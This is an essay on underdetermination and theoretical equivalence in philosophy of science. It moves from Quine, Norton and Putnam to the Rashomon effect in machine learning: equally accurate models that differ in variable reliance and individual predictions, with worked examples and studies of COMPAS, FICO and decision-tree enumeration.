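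This condition about vocabulary matters for Quine's example. The theories "there is exactly one thing, and it is charged" and "there is exactly one thing, and it is not charged" become each other when we translate "charged" as "not charged", and translating twice restores the original. They are therefore intertranslatable, but they are not definitionally equivalent, because they contradict each other. The electron and molecule theories also share their vocabulary. To show that they are definitionally equivalent, we must first rename the altered theory's terms, say to "electron*" and "molecule*", and so assume that its author did not mean by "electron" what we mean.

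A formal test can show that two theories have the same structure, but we still have to know what their words mean. Two physicists who both use "charged" in the ordinary sense do disagree if one says a particle is charged and the other denies it, even though a translation would remove the contradiction. Quine reports a similar maneuver by Donald Davidson. If one theory affirms a theoretical sentence that an empirically equivalent theory denies, we can make the theories logically compatible by spelling one of the sentence's terms differently in each. This always works, so whether two theories contradict each other on paper is a poor guide to whether they really conflict.

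### Criteria that allow new objects

Definitional equivalence lets us introduce new words for the objects a theory already has, but no new objects. This is too strict for some pairs of theories that mathematicians regard as equivalent. For example, plane geometry can be formulated with only points as its objects or with only lines. We can construct lines in the points-only theory by treating each pair of distinct points as a line, and counting two pairs as the same line if all their points lie in a row. Likewise, pairs of crossing lines can serve as points in the lines-only theory, where two pairs count as the same point if all their lines cross at one place. Barrett and Halvorson later developed *Morita equivalence*, a criterion that permits such constructions. It lets a theory define new kinds of objects by forming pairs, selecting some objects from a kind, merging kinds, or treating several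 objects as one.

Halvorson and the philosopher of physics James Weatherall have also worked with *categorical equivalence*. This criterion compares the situations that each theory allows, together with the ways of mapping one situation onto another that preserve everything that is real according to the theory. The theories are equivalent if these two systems of situations and mappings match. The criterion is easier to apply to physics because the theories don't have to be written as sentences in a formal language. It is also more permissive, since two systems can match even when neither theory can define the other's terms.

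Weatherall compared the two versions of Newton's theory of gravity, one with a gravitational force and the other with curved spacetime. It is straightforward to get from the force to the curvature, because the straight paths that bodies would follow without gravity, together with the force that deflects them, determine a single set of curved paths. Going back is harder, because different combinations of straight paths and forces can produce the same curved paths. Suppose everything in the universe has an extra acceleration of one meter per second squared in the same direction. In the version with forces, we could attribute this acceleration to a uniform gravitational field, or we could say that bodies move this way when no force acts on them. Both descriptions correspond to the same curved spacetime.

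Glymour concluded that the two versions are not equivalent, because the curved paths do not determine a unique force. Weatherall argues that the answer depends on how we understand the version with forces. If different ways of dividing up the motion represent different situations, that version contains distinctions that the other lacks. If they all represent the same situation, the two theories are categorically equivalent. Categorical equivalence makes the question precise, but we still need a reason from physics to prefer one understanding to the other.

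### Two tests from physics

Textbooks often present quantum mechanics as a clear case of theoretical equivalence. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and others introduced matrix mechanics, which represents quantities such as momentum by tables of numbers. The following year Erwin Schrödinger introduced wave mechanics, which represents a particle by a wave that changes over time. In modern notation, let ψ be the state of a system at the start, A the quantity we measure, and U the operation that carries the state forward to the time of the measurement. The predicted average result is

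⟨Uψ, A(Uψ)⟩ = ⟨ψ, (U†AU)ψ⟩

The angle brackets combine two states into a number, and U becomes U† when it moves to the other side of the comma. On the left, the state changes over time and the quantity stays fixed, as in wave mechanics. On the right, the state stays fixed and the quantity changes, as in matrix mechanics. The predictions are identical. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, say it was therefore natural to see the disagreement as one about where to write the variable t.

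Schrödinger and Carl Eckart each published an argument for the equivalence of wave mechanics and matrix mechanics in 1926, and physicists soon accepted it. But Magnus draws on F. A. Muller (1997), who concluded that Schrödinger's argument failed and that the two theories did not yet make the same predictions. Schrödinger thought of an electron as a vibrating lump of charge that spreads out over time. If he was right, a detector in a small region should register only part of the electron's charge. Matrix mechanics made no such prediction, because it had no straightforward way to represent positions in space.

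Physicists later gave up the spread-out charge and added the assumption that the wave becomes localized when someone observes it. Within a decade of the original papers, John von Neumann had expressed both approaches in one mathematical framework. A philosopher who deferred to physicists in 1926 would have been wrong to call that year's theories equivalent, although their successors were. Physicists' belief in the equivalence may have helped make it true by giving them a reason to develop the two theories toward each other.

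Philosophers still disagree about whether the two standard formulations of classical mechanics are equivalent. Consider a body of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting position. In the *Lagrangian* formulation, we describe the body by its position and its velocity v, and we derive its motion from the difference between its kinetic and potential energy:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

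d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x, which gives m · dv/dt = −kx

In the *Hamiltonian* formulation, we describe the body by its position and its momentum p, and we use the sum of the two energies:

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx

Substituting p = mv turns either description into the other. A neural network that learned one description could have learned the same physics as a network that learned the other, although the quantities inside them would differ.

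In 2009 Jill North argued that the formulations are nevertheless not equivalent. Very roughly, she holds that the space of positions and velocities in Lagrangian mechanics needs a notion of distance, whereas the space of positions and momenta in Hamiltonian mechanics needs only something like a notion of area, which is less structure. She infers that the Hamiltonian formulation is the better guide to what the world is like. Erik Curiel has argued for preferring the Lagrangian formulation instead, and Barrett has disputed North's comparison of the two spaces. Barrett later applied categorical equivalence to the question and found that the answer depends on how we specify the theories. They can be equivalent if we confine both to systems in which velocity and momentum determine each other, as they do for the spring, but they are not equivalent on other, more general specifications. The easy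 translation for the spring is therefore good evidence that both formulations describe the same motion, but it doesn't settle how much structure each attributes to the world.

### Does a short proof of equivalence give the game away?

Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that philosophers weaken the case for underdetermination when they display pairs of empirically equivalent theories. If they can prove the equivalence in a few pages, he thinks, the two theories may well be one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

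1. To prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, we need a manageable description of those consequences.
2. This description will almost certainly use each theory's central theoretical terms. If we could summarize everything observable without them, we would have no need for them.
3. A short proof must therefore connect the two sets of theoretical terms, which is practical only if the theories are very similar in structure.
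4. If we can convert each structure into the other without loss, the theories are strong candidates for being the same theory.
5. If one theory has some additional structure, we don't need it to derive the observations, because the other theory does without it. The addition is then a strong candidate for representing nothing physical.

Hendrik Lorentz's electrodynamics is an example of a theory with additional structure. Lorentz held that a medium called the ether defines a true state of rest, and that rods shrink and clocks slow down when they move through the ether. Einstein's special relativity predicts the same measurements without a true state of rest. To get from Lorentz's theory to Einstein's, we accept the readings of moving rods and clocks as the true lengths and times, and drop the ether's state of rest, which no observation could identify. Lorentz went on defending his theory long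 after 1905, and Norton grants that he was not logically required to stop.

Frost-Arnold and Magnus find the same reasoning in Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. When a magnet and a metal conductor move relative to each other, a current flows in the conductor. According to the physics of the day, a moving magnet creates an electric field that drives the current, but if the conductor moves instead, no such field exists and an electromotive force arises in the conductor. The current is the same either way. Einstein concluded that both descriptions are of a single situation, because only the relative motion is real, and not that one description was true and we could never know which.

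The main objection is that we need a reason to discard the extra structure. Norton claims only that the theories are strong candidates for being the same. Frost-Arnold and Magnus consider a bolder version of his argument, which concludes that the theories probably are the same, and reply that this conclusion depends on whether we have good grounds for believing in fewer things. Before anyone had built a neutrino detector, it would have been rash to dismiss neutrinos as superfluous, since physicists reasonably expected to detect them eventually. Absolute velocity is different, because no improvement to our instruments would bring us closer to detecting it. Even so, Frost-Arnold and Magnus note that David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics requires absolute velocities, so physicists might one day need them again.

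They also think that extra structure may be worth keeping if it helps scientists develop a theory. Newton could not see how to do mechanics without absolute velocity, and nineteenth-century physicists could reasonably hope to measure the earth's motion through the ether. On this view, Einstein was right to discard absolute rest in 1905, but Newton would not have been right to do so in his own day. This seems correct about what it was reasonable to believe, but whether two theories make the same claims should not depend on the date. A better description is that Einstein replaced theories that made a claim about absolute rest with one that did not.

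The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* add that we have no general guarantee of finding a formulation without the extra structure. Even if we find one, calling the old theories notational variants requires strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning. Lorentz could say that he knew what he meant by rest in the ether, and that his claim was true or false whether or not anyone could check it.

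The topology of space is a further problem for Norton, because there is a fairly short argument that an observer may never discover it. The rival descriptions agree about the region she can see, much as Norton would expect, but we can't obtain either one by removing an extra part from the other. Norton is less sure what to say about such examples, and he gives them little weight because he finds them contrived. They deserve more weight if Belot is right that our own universe is probably like this.

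### Three objects or seven

Hilary Putnam argued that even the question of how many objects exist can have more than one correct answer, a view he called *conceptual relativity*. Suppose a world contains only three individuals, a, b and c. One person counts three objects. Another follows certain Polish logicians in holding that any objects taken together form a further object, their sum. She counts seven: a, b, c, a + b, a + c, b + c and a + b + c. With n individuals, she would count 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Putnam held that both counts are correct, because the world doesn't fix a single meaning for "object" or "exists".

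The two people can translate each other's statements. When the second says "There is an object that has both a and b as parts", the first can understand her to mean that some group of individuals includes both a and b. When the first says "There are exactly three objects", the second can understand him to mean that there are exactly three objects without smaller parts. Definitional equivalence does not cover this case, since one theory has more objects than the other, but Morita equivalence does. From the three individuals, we can construct the two-part sums as unordered pairs of different individuals, and then add one more object for the whole.

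Whether the two counts disagree depends on what the speakers mean by "object". If the first uses the word only for things without smaller parts and the second also uses it for sums, both can be right, and the example is no more surprising than a temperature that is 20 in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit. If both mean anything that exists at all, they disagree about whether sums exist and cannot both be right. Putnam tried to avoid this choice by denying that "anything that exists at all" has one meaning that both could share.

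Putnam's opponents answer that philosophers who argue about sums do understand each other. Theodore Sider, for example, thinks that one meaning of "exists" may match the structure of the world better than the others. If so, one way of dividing the world into objects is privileged, even if we can translate between them all. The translation can't refute Sider, for the same reason that translating "charged" as "not charged" can't end a real dispute about charge. But it does make it hard to see what else the two people could disagree about, since they agree about where a, b and c are and how these objects behave. Putnam's example therefore gives us good reason not to compare counts until we know what each person is counting, but it doesn't establish that the world has no preferred division into objects.

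### Relabeling a neural network

In a small neural network, we can work out exactly which changes are only changes of notation. Consider a network that takes a number x and passes it through three *hidden units*, which are the intermediate steps between its input and its output:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + v₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂) + v₃ tanh(w₃x + b₃) + c

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The adjustable numbers v, w, b and c are the network's *weights*.

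We can list the three units in any order without changing the sum. This gives 3! = 6 arrangements. We can also use the fact that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If we reverse the signs of a unit's w, b and v, the two minus signs cancel. For example,

2 tanh(3x + 1) = −2 tanh(−3x − 1)

for every x. We can do this or not for each of the three units, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. Altogether there are

3! × 2³ = 6 × 8 = 48

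settings of the weights that compute the same function. For ten hidden units, the number is 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion.

The count of 48 holds only if no unit is superfluous. If v₁ is zero, for instance, w₁ and b₁ can take any value without affecting the output, so infinitely many settings compute the same function. The mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that in networks of this kind without superfluous units, reordering units and reversing signs are the only changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged.

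These changes resemble Quine's exchange of words. Calling a hidden unit the first rather than the third matters no more than calling a molecule an "electron", and reversing its signs is like calling the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative. Someone comparing two networks weight by weight could easily miss this. If we average the weights of the two expressions above, all three become zero and the resulting unit always outputs zero, even though the two original units behaved identically.

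Networks that differ only by such relabeling should count as one model. Other networks compute the same function by different internal steps. Suppose one network calculates x² − y² by squaring each number and subtracting, while another adds the numbers, subtracts them, and multiplies the results. For x = 5 and y = 3, the first computes 25 and 9, the second computes 8 and 2, and both arrive at 16. No relabeling turns the squares into the sum and difference, because the squares do not determine them. If we change y to −3, the squares are still 25 and 9, but the sum becomes 2 and the difference 8. By Sussmann's theorem, two of the three-unit networks above cannot differ in this way unless they have superfluous units, but networks with more layers can.

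Two neural networks that give the same output for every input are empirically equivalent if we observe only their inputs and outputs. But a researcher can also record the quantities a network computes between input and output, or change one and see how the output responds. Physicists comparing two theories of the electron have no such direct access to what the theories describe, so a disagreement about how a network works is often easier to settle than one between empirically equivalent theories in physics.

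Two models can also have equal error while computing different functions, like the cubic curves through three points. Their outputs can differ even on the data they were fitted to. If two models each misdiagnose 5 of the same 100 patients, and the two groups of 5 don't overlap, their diagnoses differ for 10 patients. No translation could make these models equivalent, since their diagnoses differ for the same patients, and data on more patients may show that one model is better.

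## The Rashomon effect in fitted models

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) named the Rashomon effect after a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa. In the film, four people witness an incident in which one person dies, and in court they report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman thought statisticians often face a similar problem when they interpret their models.

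### Breiman's examples

His simplest example is linear regression, which predicts a quantity y by multiplying each of several variables by a number, its *coefficient*, and adding up the results. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses only five of them. The number of ways to choose five is

30! / (5! × 25!) = 142,506

which Breiman rounds to 140,000. Researchers usually keep the equation with the lowest error and forget the others. But Breiman says that many of the others generally have an error within 1% of the lowest, and that this is also true on a *test set*, which is data that the researcher holds back from the fitting. He gives three possible equations as an illustration:

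y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂

y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

The three equations use 14 variables in total, and only x₈ appears in more than one of them. If y were blood pressure and the variables were foods, three doctors who each used a different equation would give their patients quite different advice.

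Breiman saw the same effect in other kinds of models. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, whose answers lead to a prediction. When he removed a random 2–3% of the data and refitted the tree, he could get a very different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, starting from different random weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima (settings of the weights that no small change can improve) with about equal test error. Breiman doesn't explain how he compared the minima, but he says each gave a different picture, so presumably they were not just relabelings of the same hidden units.

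Breiman concluded that when we fit a model and interpret it, our conclusions "are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". One of his examples is a study of whether a university discriminated against women in setting salaries. The analysts fitted a linear regression that predicted salary from gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman complained that nobody had done much to check whether a linear equation could have produced the data. The university may well have discriminated, but the coefficient was evidence of this only if the equation reasonably described how it set salaries.

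Standard checks of fit are not much help in choosing between models. Breiman simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, and found that standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Two statisticians could therefore fit different models to the same data, run all the standard checks, and reach different conclusions about how the data arose. Breiman thought statisticians should value predictive accuracy above simplicity, but that doesn't help them choose between equally accurate models. His examples show that a good fit is weak evidence that a particular model gets the mechanism right, though they don't show that every model gets it wrong.

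### The Rashomon set and its size

In symbols, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

Here F is the hypothesis class, L(f) is the loss of model f, L* is the lowest loss of any model in F, and ε is the tolerance. For example, the cubic curves through three data points all have zero loss, so they belong to the Rashomon set even if ε is zero.

The *Rashomon ratio* is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) measures size by counting the models if the class is finite, and otherwise by a measure such as volume. A very large set can have a very small ratio. With ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees with at most four splits on the way to any leaf. If a trillion of them were nearly optimal, the ratio would be about one in a billion.

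Researchers define the Rashomon set in slightly different ways. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model rather than from the best one. The reference might be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how serious an injury is. They also distinguish the *empirical* Rashomon set, which depends on the loss in the sample, from the *population* Rashomon set, which depends on the expected loss over the population the sample was drawn from. A model can belong to one and not the other, because a low loss in a small sample may be due to chance.

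No single value of ε is correct. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best on new data. This is sensible because a model that does slightly worse on the training data may do better on new data.

### Two correlated variables

A small regression shows how models that fit almost equally well can differ about what matters. Suppose that farmers nearly always use two fertilizers in similar amounts, x₁ and x₂, and that crop growth y is

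y = x₁ + x₂ + noise

We measure everything relative to its average. The two fertilizers and the noise each have a variance of 1, the noise is independent of the fertilizers, and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.99. A model with coefficients (a, b) predicts growth of ax₁ + bx₂. Its expected squared error is

L(a, b) = 1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − b)² + 2 × 0.99 × (1 − a)(1 − b)

The 1 at the start is the noise, which no model can predict. The last term is negative when one coefficient is too high and the other too low, because the two mistakes then nearly cancel. For three particular models, we get

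L(1, 1) = 1
L(2, 0) = 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.98 = 1.02
L(0, 2) = 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.98 = 1.02

With a tolerance of 0.02, all three models belong to the Rashomon set. But a farmer who took (2, 0) to describe how crops grow would conclude that the second fertilizer is useless, while taking (0, 2) that way would lead to the same conclusion about the first.

The data constrain the combined effect of the fertilizers much more tightly than its division between them. Raising both coefficients to 1.1 increases the loss to about 1.04, so their sum has to stay close to 2. Raising one coefficient by t and lowering the other by t increases the loss by only 0.02t². With a tolerance of 0.05, the set even includes (2.5, −0.5), a model in which the second fertilizer harms the crop.

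If farmers start choosing the two amounts independently, the correlation falls to 0 and the last term disappears. The loss of (1, 1) is still 1, but the loss of (2, 0) and (0, 2) rises from 1.02 to 3, although neither the models nor the way crops grow has changed.

### Which variables good models rely on

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a model depends on a variable by scrambling the variable, so that each case gets a value from some other, randomly chosen case. The *model reliance* is

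loss with the variable scrambled / loss without scrambling

A reliance of 1 means scrambling makes no difference to the loss, and a reliance of 2 means scrambling doubles it. In the fertilizer example, scrambling x₁ raises the loss of (1, 1) from 1 to 3, a reliance of 3, and the loss of (2, 0) from 1.02 to 8.98, a reliance of about 8.8. The reliance of (0, 2) on x₁ is exactly 1.

*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a variable among models in the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the variable, and if the highest is close to 1, none does. For x₁ and a tolerance of 0.02, the range is about 1 to 8.8, so we can't tell from the fit alone whether the first fertilizer matters.

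Fisher and colleagues used this range to study COMPAS, a commercial model they could not inspect, which American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. They fitted a flexible class of models that predicted COMPAS scores from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and worked out how much a good model could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them are probably not the main factors behind the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't verify.

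Credit data from the company FICO show how much reliance on a feature can vary between models that people use in practice. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of models that use 23 features to predict whether a person would default on a loan. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to 73.8% for a model that adds up scores in two stages. The table gives the reliance of four of these models on three features: an outside estimate of the person's credit risk, the number of recent credit inquiries, and the share of available revolving credit already in use.

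| Model | Test accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent inquiries | Share of credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the values for the share of credit in use raises the loss of logistic regression by 23% but doesn't change the loss of the additive model. The four accuracies are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, and each varied by more than that between test sets, so accuracy gives little reason to trust one row of the table over another.

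Despite these figures, the models may use much the same information. The (2, 0) model doesn't use x₂, but x₁ carries nearly the same information. Similarly, the additive model may get information about a person's debts from some of the other 20 features. We can conclude that a feature's importance to one good model is a poor guide to its importance to another, but not that only one of the models uses information about debt.

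Even the range of reliance across all good models can be unstable. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) gives an example in which the range is computed from two random resamples of the same data. On a scale where 0 means no reliance, the range for one variable is −0.1 to 0.33 in the first resample and 0.33 to 0.36 in the second. From the first we would conclude that some good models don't need the variable, and from the second that all of them do. To address this instability, the paper examines how importance is distributed over many resamples.

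### Which predictions depend on the choice of model

Breiman was concerned with conflicting explanations, but good models can also make conflicting predictions about the same person. Marx and colleagues call this *predictive multiplicity* and define two measures of it. Both compare a baseline model h₀, normally the one with the lowest error, with every model h whose error rate is at most ε higher.

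*Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one of these models disagrees with the baseline:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σ maxₕ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

*Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if we replaced the baseline with a single other model:

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The square brackets equal 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. For ambiguity, we can pick a different model for each person, but for discrepancy a single model has to produce all the changes, so discrepancy can't be larger than ambiguity.

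Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference between discrepancy and ambiguity with 100 data points, which we can think of as patients. Of these, 25 took neither of two drugs, 25 took only the first, 25 took only the second, and 25 took both. Those who took exactly one drug recovered and the rest did not. A linear classifier gives each drug a weight, adds up the weights of the drugs a patient took, and predicts recovery if the total is above some threshold. No linear classifier gets all four groups right. The best get three right, and there are four ways to do this, depending on which group they get wrong. Any two of these classifiers disagree about 50 patients, so the discrepancy is 50%. But every patient gets a different prediction from at least one of them, so the ambiguity is 100%. All four have the same error, so this happens even with a tolerance of zero.

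Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree more often than they make mistakes between them. This gives

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of h₀) + ε

In the drug example, the error rate is 25% and the discrepancy reaches the limit of 50%. Two models that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases, however differently they work inside.

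Marx and colleagues mainly applied their measures to data that ProPublica collected for its investigation of COMPAS. The best linear classifier for predicting whether a person would be rearrested was wrong about 32.7% of people in the training data. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity was 44%, so the prediction for nearly half the people depended on which good model one used. For one person, the best classifier predicted a rearrest, while another model with the same training and test error predicted none. Across eight datasets about reoffending, the ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%.

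Marx and colleagues also tried a less thorough method. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings and compared their predictions, which gave a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. The exact calculation, which searched all linear classifiers, gave more than four times as much ambiguity. Agreement among many models trained in similar ways therefore doesn't show that all equally good models would agree.

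Ambiguous predictions can also be more common in some groups than in others. On data about violent crime, predictions were ambiguous for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the measures to models that predict probabilities, found a different pattern for the risk of rearrest, with ambiguous predictions for 39% of African Americans, 49% of white people and 98% of Hispanic people. It also found that the results vary considerably with the measure of performance that defines a good model. Both measures therefore depend on more than the dataset, and a figure such as 44% means little without the class of models, the loss and the tolerance.

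### Listing every good decision tree

For some classes, researchers can now list the whole Rashomon set. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to do this for decision trees. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, scores each tree by

(share of cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is a penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

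TreeFARMS can't check every tree, so it rules out large groups of them at once. Suppose the best tree scores 0.35 and we want all trees within 5% of that, so the limit is 0.3675. Each leaf adds 0.01 to the score. If a half-built tree has seven leaves, and the ones that are already final get 30% of all cases wrong, its score will be at least 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37, even if the rest of the tree is perfect. TreeFARMS can therefore discard every tree that begins this way.

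On the COMPAS data, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees within 15% of the best score when λ was 0.005. Rudin and colleagues display only the 1,365 best trees for the same data. The number of good trees depends so much on the settings that it is not very informative by itself.

Xin and colleagues also compared TreeFARMS with standard ways of generating many trees, such as fitting them to different parts of the data. On Monk2, an artificial test problem, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees according to their probability found 488 different trees, and other methods found around 20,000. Most of the trees from the standard methods were not good enough to be in the Rashomon set.

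The full list of good models shows what they have in common as well as where they differ. In survey data about who would accept a coupon for a bar, the features recording how often a person went to bars had both the highest minimum and the highest maximum reliance across the good models. Many different trees fit these data well, but they all depended most on the same features. The Rashomon effect therefore doesn't rule out using data to identify which variables matter for prediction.

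*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the raw counts exaggerate the variety, because different trees can make the same prediction for every possible input. For example, a tree that predicts rearrest only for people who are under 25 and have several prior offenses can check either age or offenses first. The researchers identified such duplicates by rewriting each tree as a logical formula in a standard form. In one analysis of the COMPAS data, the Rashomon set had about 12,785 trees. Removing those with trivial redundancies left 3,913, of which only 2,135 differed from one another in their prediction for at least one input. For a dataset about coupons, the number fell from 666 to 55.

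These duplicates resemble theories that differ only in notation, but the order in which a tree checks the variables can matter in practice. If a person's age is missing and she has no prior offenses, only the tree that checks offenses first can make a prediction. Some common measures of variable importance also differ between the two trees.

Trees that differ as formulas may make the same predictions for everyone in a dataset, because they disagree only about combinations of features that nobody in it has. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, grouped near-optimal trees by their predictions and found far fewer groups than trees. When they raised the tolerance, the number of trees grew but the number of distinct sets of predictions stayed fairly stable. A trillion good trees may therefore give far fewer than a trillion different accounts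 of the data. Ambiguity and discrepancy avoid this problem, because adding trees with duplicate predictions to the set doesn't change them.

The algorithms have improved quickly. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes one that finds the trees in order, starting with the best, and is up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. It needed more than 34 hours on a dataset with 5,000 records and 472 features. The approximate method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) needed 35 seconds on the same dataset, while an older approximate method ran for 43 minutes and found no trees in the target set.

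### How this differs from empirical equivalence

In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, D'Amour compares the Rashomon effect to a problem in causal inference, where many causal accounts can fit the same observed statistics. He calls this analogy inexact. The comparison with empirically equivalent theories is also inexact, because models in a Rashomon set only have to fit approximately, on one distribution of data, and are compared only with other models in a chosen hypothesis class.

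Because the fit is approximate, the models can make different predictions for individual cases, and more data of the same kind can often distinguish them. If the variables and the noise in the fertilizer example follow bell curves, the (2, 0) model will fit better than the true model in about 24% of samples of 100 fields. With samples of 800 fields, this falls to about 2%, so the underdetermination is transient.

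Approximate fit also differs from empirical equivalence in that it is not transitive. If theory A is empirically equivalent to B, and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. But with a tolerance of 0.02, a model with a loss of 1.02 is close enough to models with losses of 1.00 and 1.04, which are not close enough to each other. The usual definition of the Rashomon set avoids this problem by comparing every model with the best one. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) instead compares models in pairs, on as many performance measures as the user chooses, so the problem can arise under its definition.

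The restriction to one distribution of data matters most when conditions change. D'Amour and 39 colleagues trained groups of neural networks that usually differed only in their random starting weights. Within each group, the networks did almost equally well on ordinary test data. The researchers then ran *stress tests* with inputs such as pixelated photographs, medical images from a different type of camera, and sentences with the gender of the pronouns changed. The results varied much more than the ordinary test scores, sometimes ten times as much. Like (1, 1) and (2, 0), the networks had seemed interchangeable only because the test data came from the same source as the training data. Two empirically equivalent theories could not differ in this way, because they make the same predictions for all observable conditions.

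The choice of hypothesis class determines which models count as rivals. Most algorithms for listing trees need yes-or-no features, so a researcher has to replace a person's age with questions such as "Is she under 25?" If none of the questions uses 30 as a cutoff, a tree that splits people at 30 is outside the class, however well it fits. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) gives the first exact algorithm that uses the order of numerical features. Its experiments show that a coarse set of questions can exclude many good trees and hide some important features.

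Kitcher demands that skeptics produce actual rivals to a theory. TreeFARMS can produce all of them within its class of models, a more complete list than philosophers have had. But Stanford's unconceived alternatives would usually lie outside any class a researcher had thought to specify, so listing every good tree doesn't tell us whether a quite different kind of model describes the process better.

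The two ideas come closest when models agree exactly on all the data that a process can generate. Suppose the correlation between the fertilizers were 1 instead of 0.99, so that farmers always used them in the same proportion. The (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) models would then make the same prediction for every field, and no amount of data from ordinary farms would distinguish them. A farmer could still tell them apart by running a trial with only one of the fertilizers, whereas under Newton's laws no experiment can measure absolute velocity.

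## What can narrow the choice

When many models fit the data equally well, a researcher can collect more data of the same kind, collect a different kind, or choose the simplest model. Which remedy works depends on why the models fit equally well, and Parikh distinguishes three causes. *Statistical multiplicity* comes from small samples and noise, and it shrinks as the sample grows. *Structural multiplicity* comes from the problem itself, for example when nobody has measured a relevant variable, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. *Procedural multiplicity* comes from the modeler's choices, such as which class of models to search and which algorithm to use.

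### More data

With data from more fields, the true model more reliably has a lower loss than the fertilizer model (2, 0). In general, the gap between a model's loss in a sample and its loss in the population is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of cases and d measures how flexible the class of models is. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many cases.

More data let us estimate the models' losses more precisely but don't widen the differences between those losses. A researcher who sticks to a tolerance of 0.02 will keep (2, 0) in her Rashomon set alongside the true model even if she has infinitely many fields. Statistical multiplicity disappears only if she also lowers the tolerance as her data accumulate.

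Sometimes a larger test set would mainly show that the models are about equally accurate. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a particular task. Across 1,000 runs with the smaller version of BERT, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation for the whole population of sentence pairs was only 0.21 points, so most of the apparent differences between runs came from which pairs happened to be in the test set. The runs that did best on one held-out set were hardly better than average on another. For the larger version, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some runs really were better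 than others, and more test data would help to identify them.

Statistical multiplicity resembles transient underdetermination, because later evidence can end it. Structural multiplicity doesn't always mean permanent underdetermination. When farmers always use two fertilizers in the same proportion, the multiplicity is structural, but the underdetermination is transient because a trial with one fertilizer would end it. The underdetermination of the topology of space may be permanent, because we may have no other kind of data to turn to. A statistical problem may also last forever, as when a historian has records of forty medieval famines and can't observe more.

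Some structural multiplicity isn't underdetermination at all. Parikh includes relabelings of a neural network's hidden units, which leave us with the same model.

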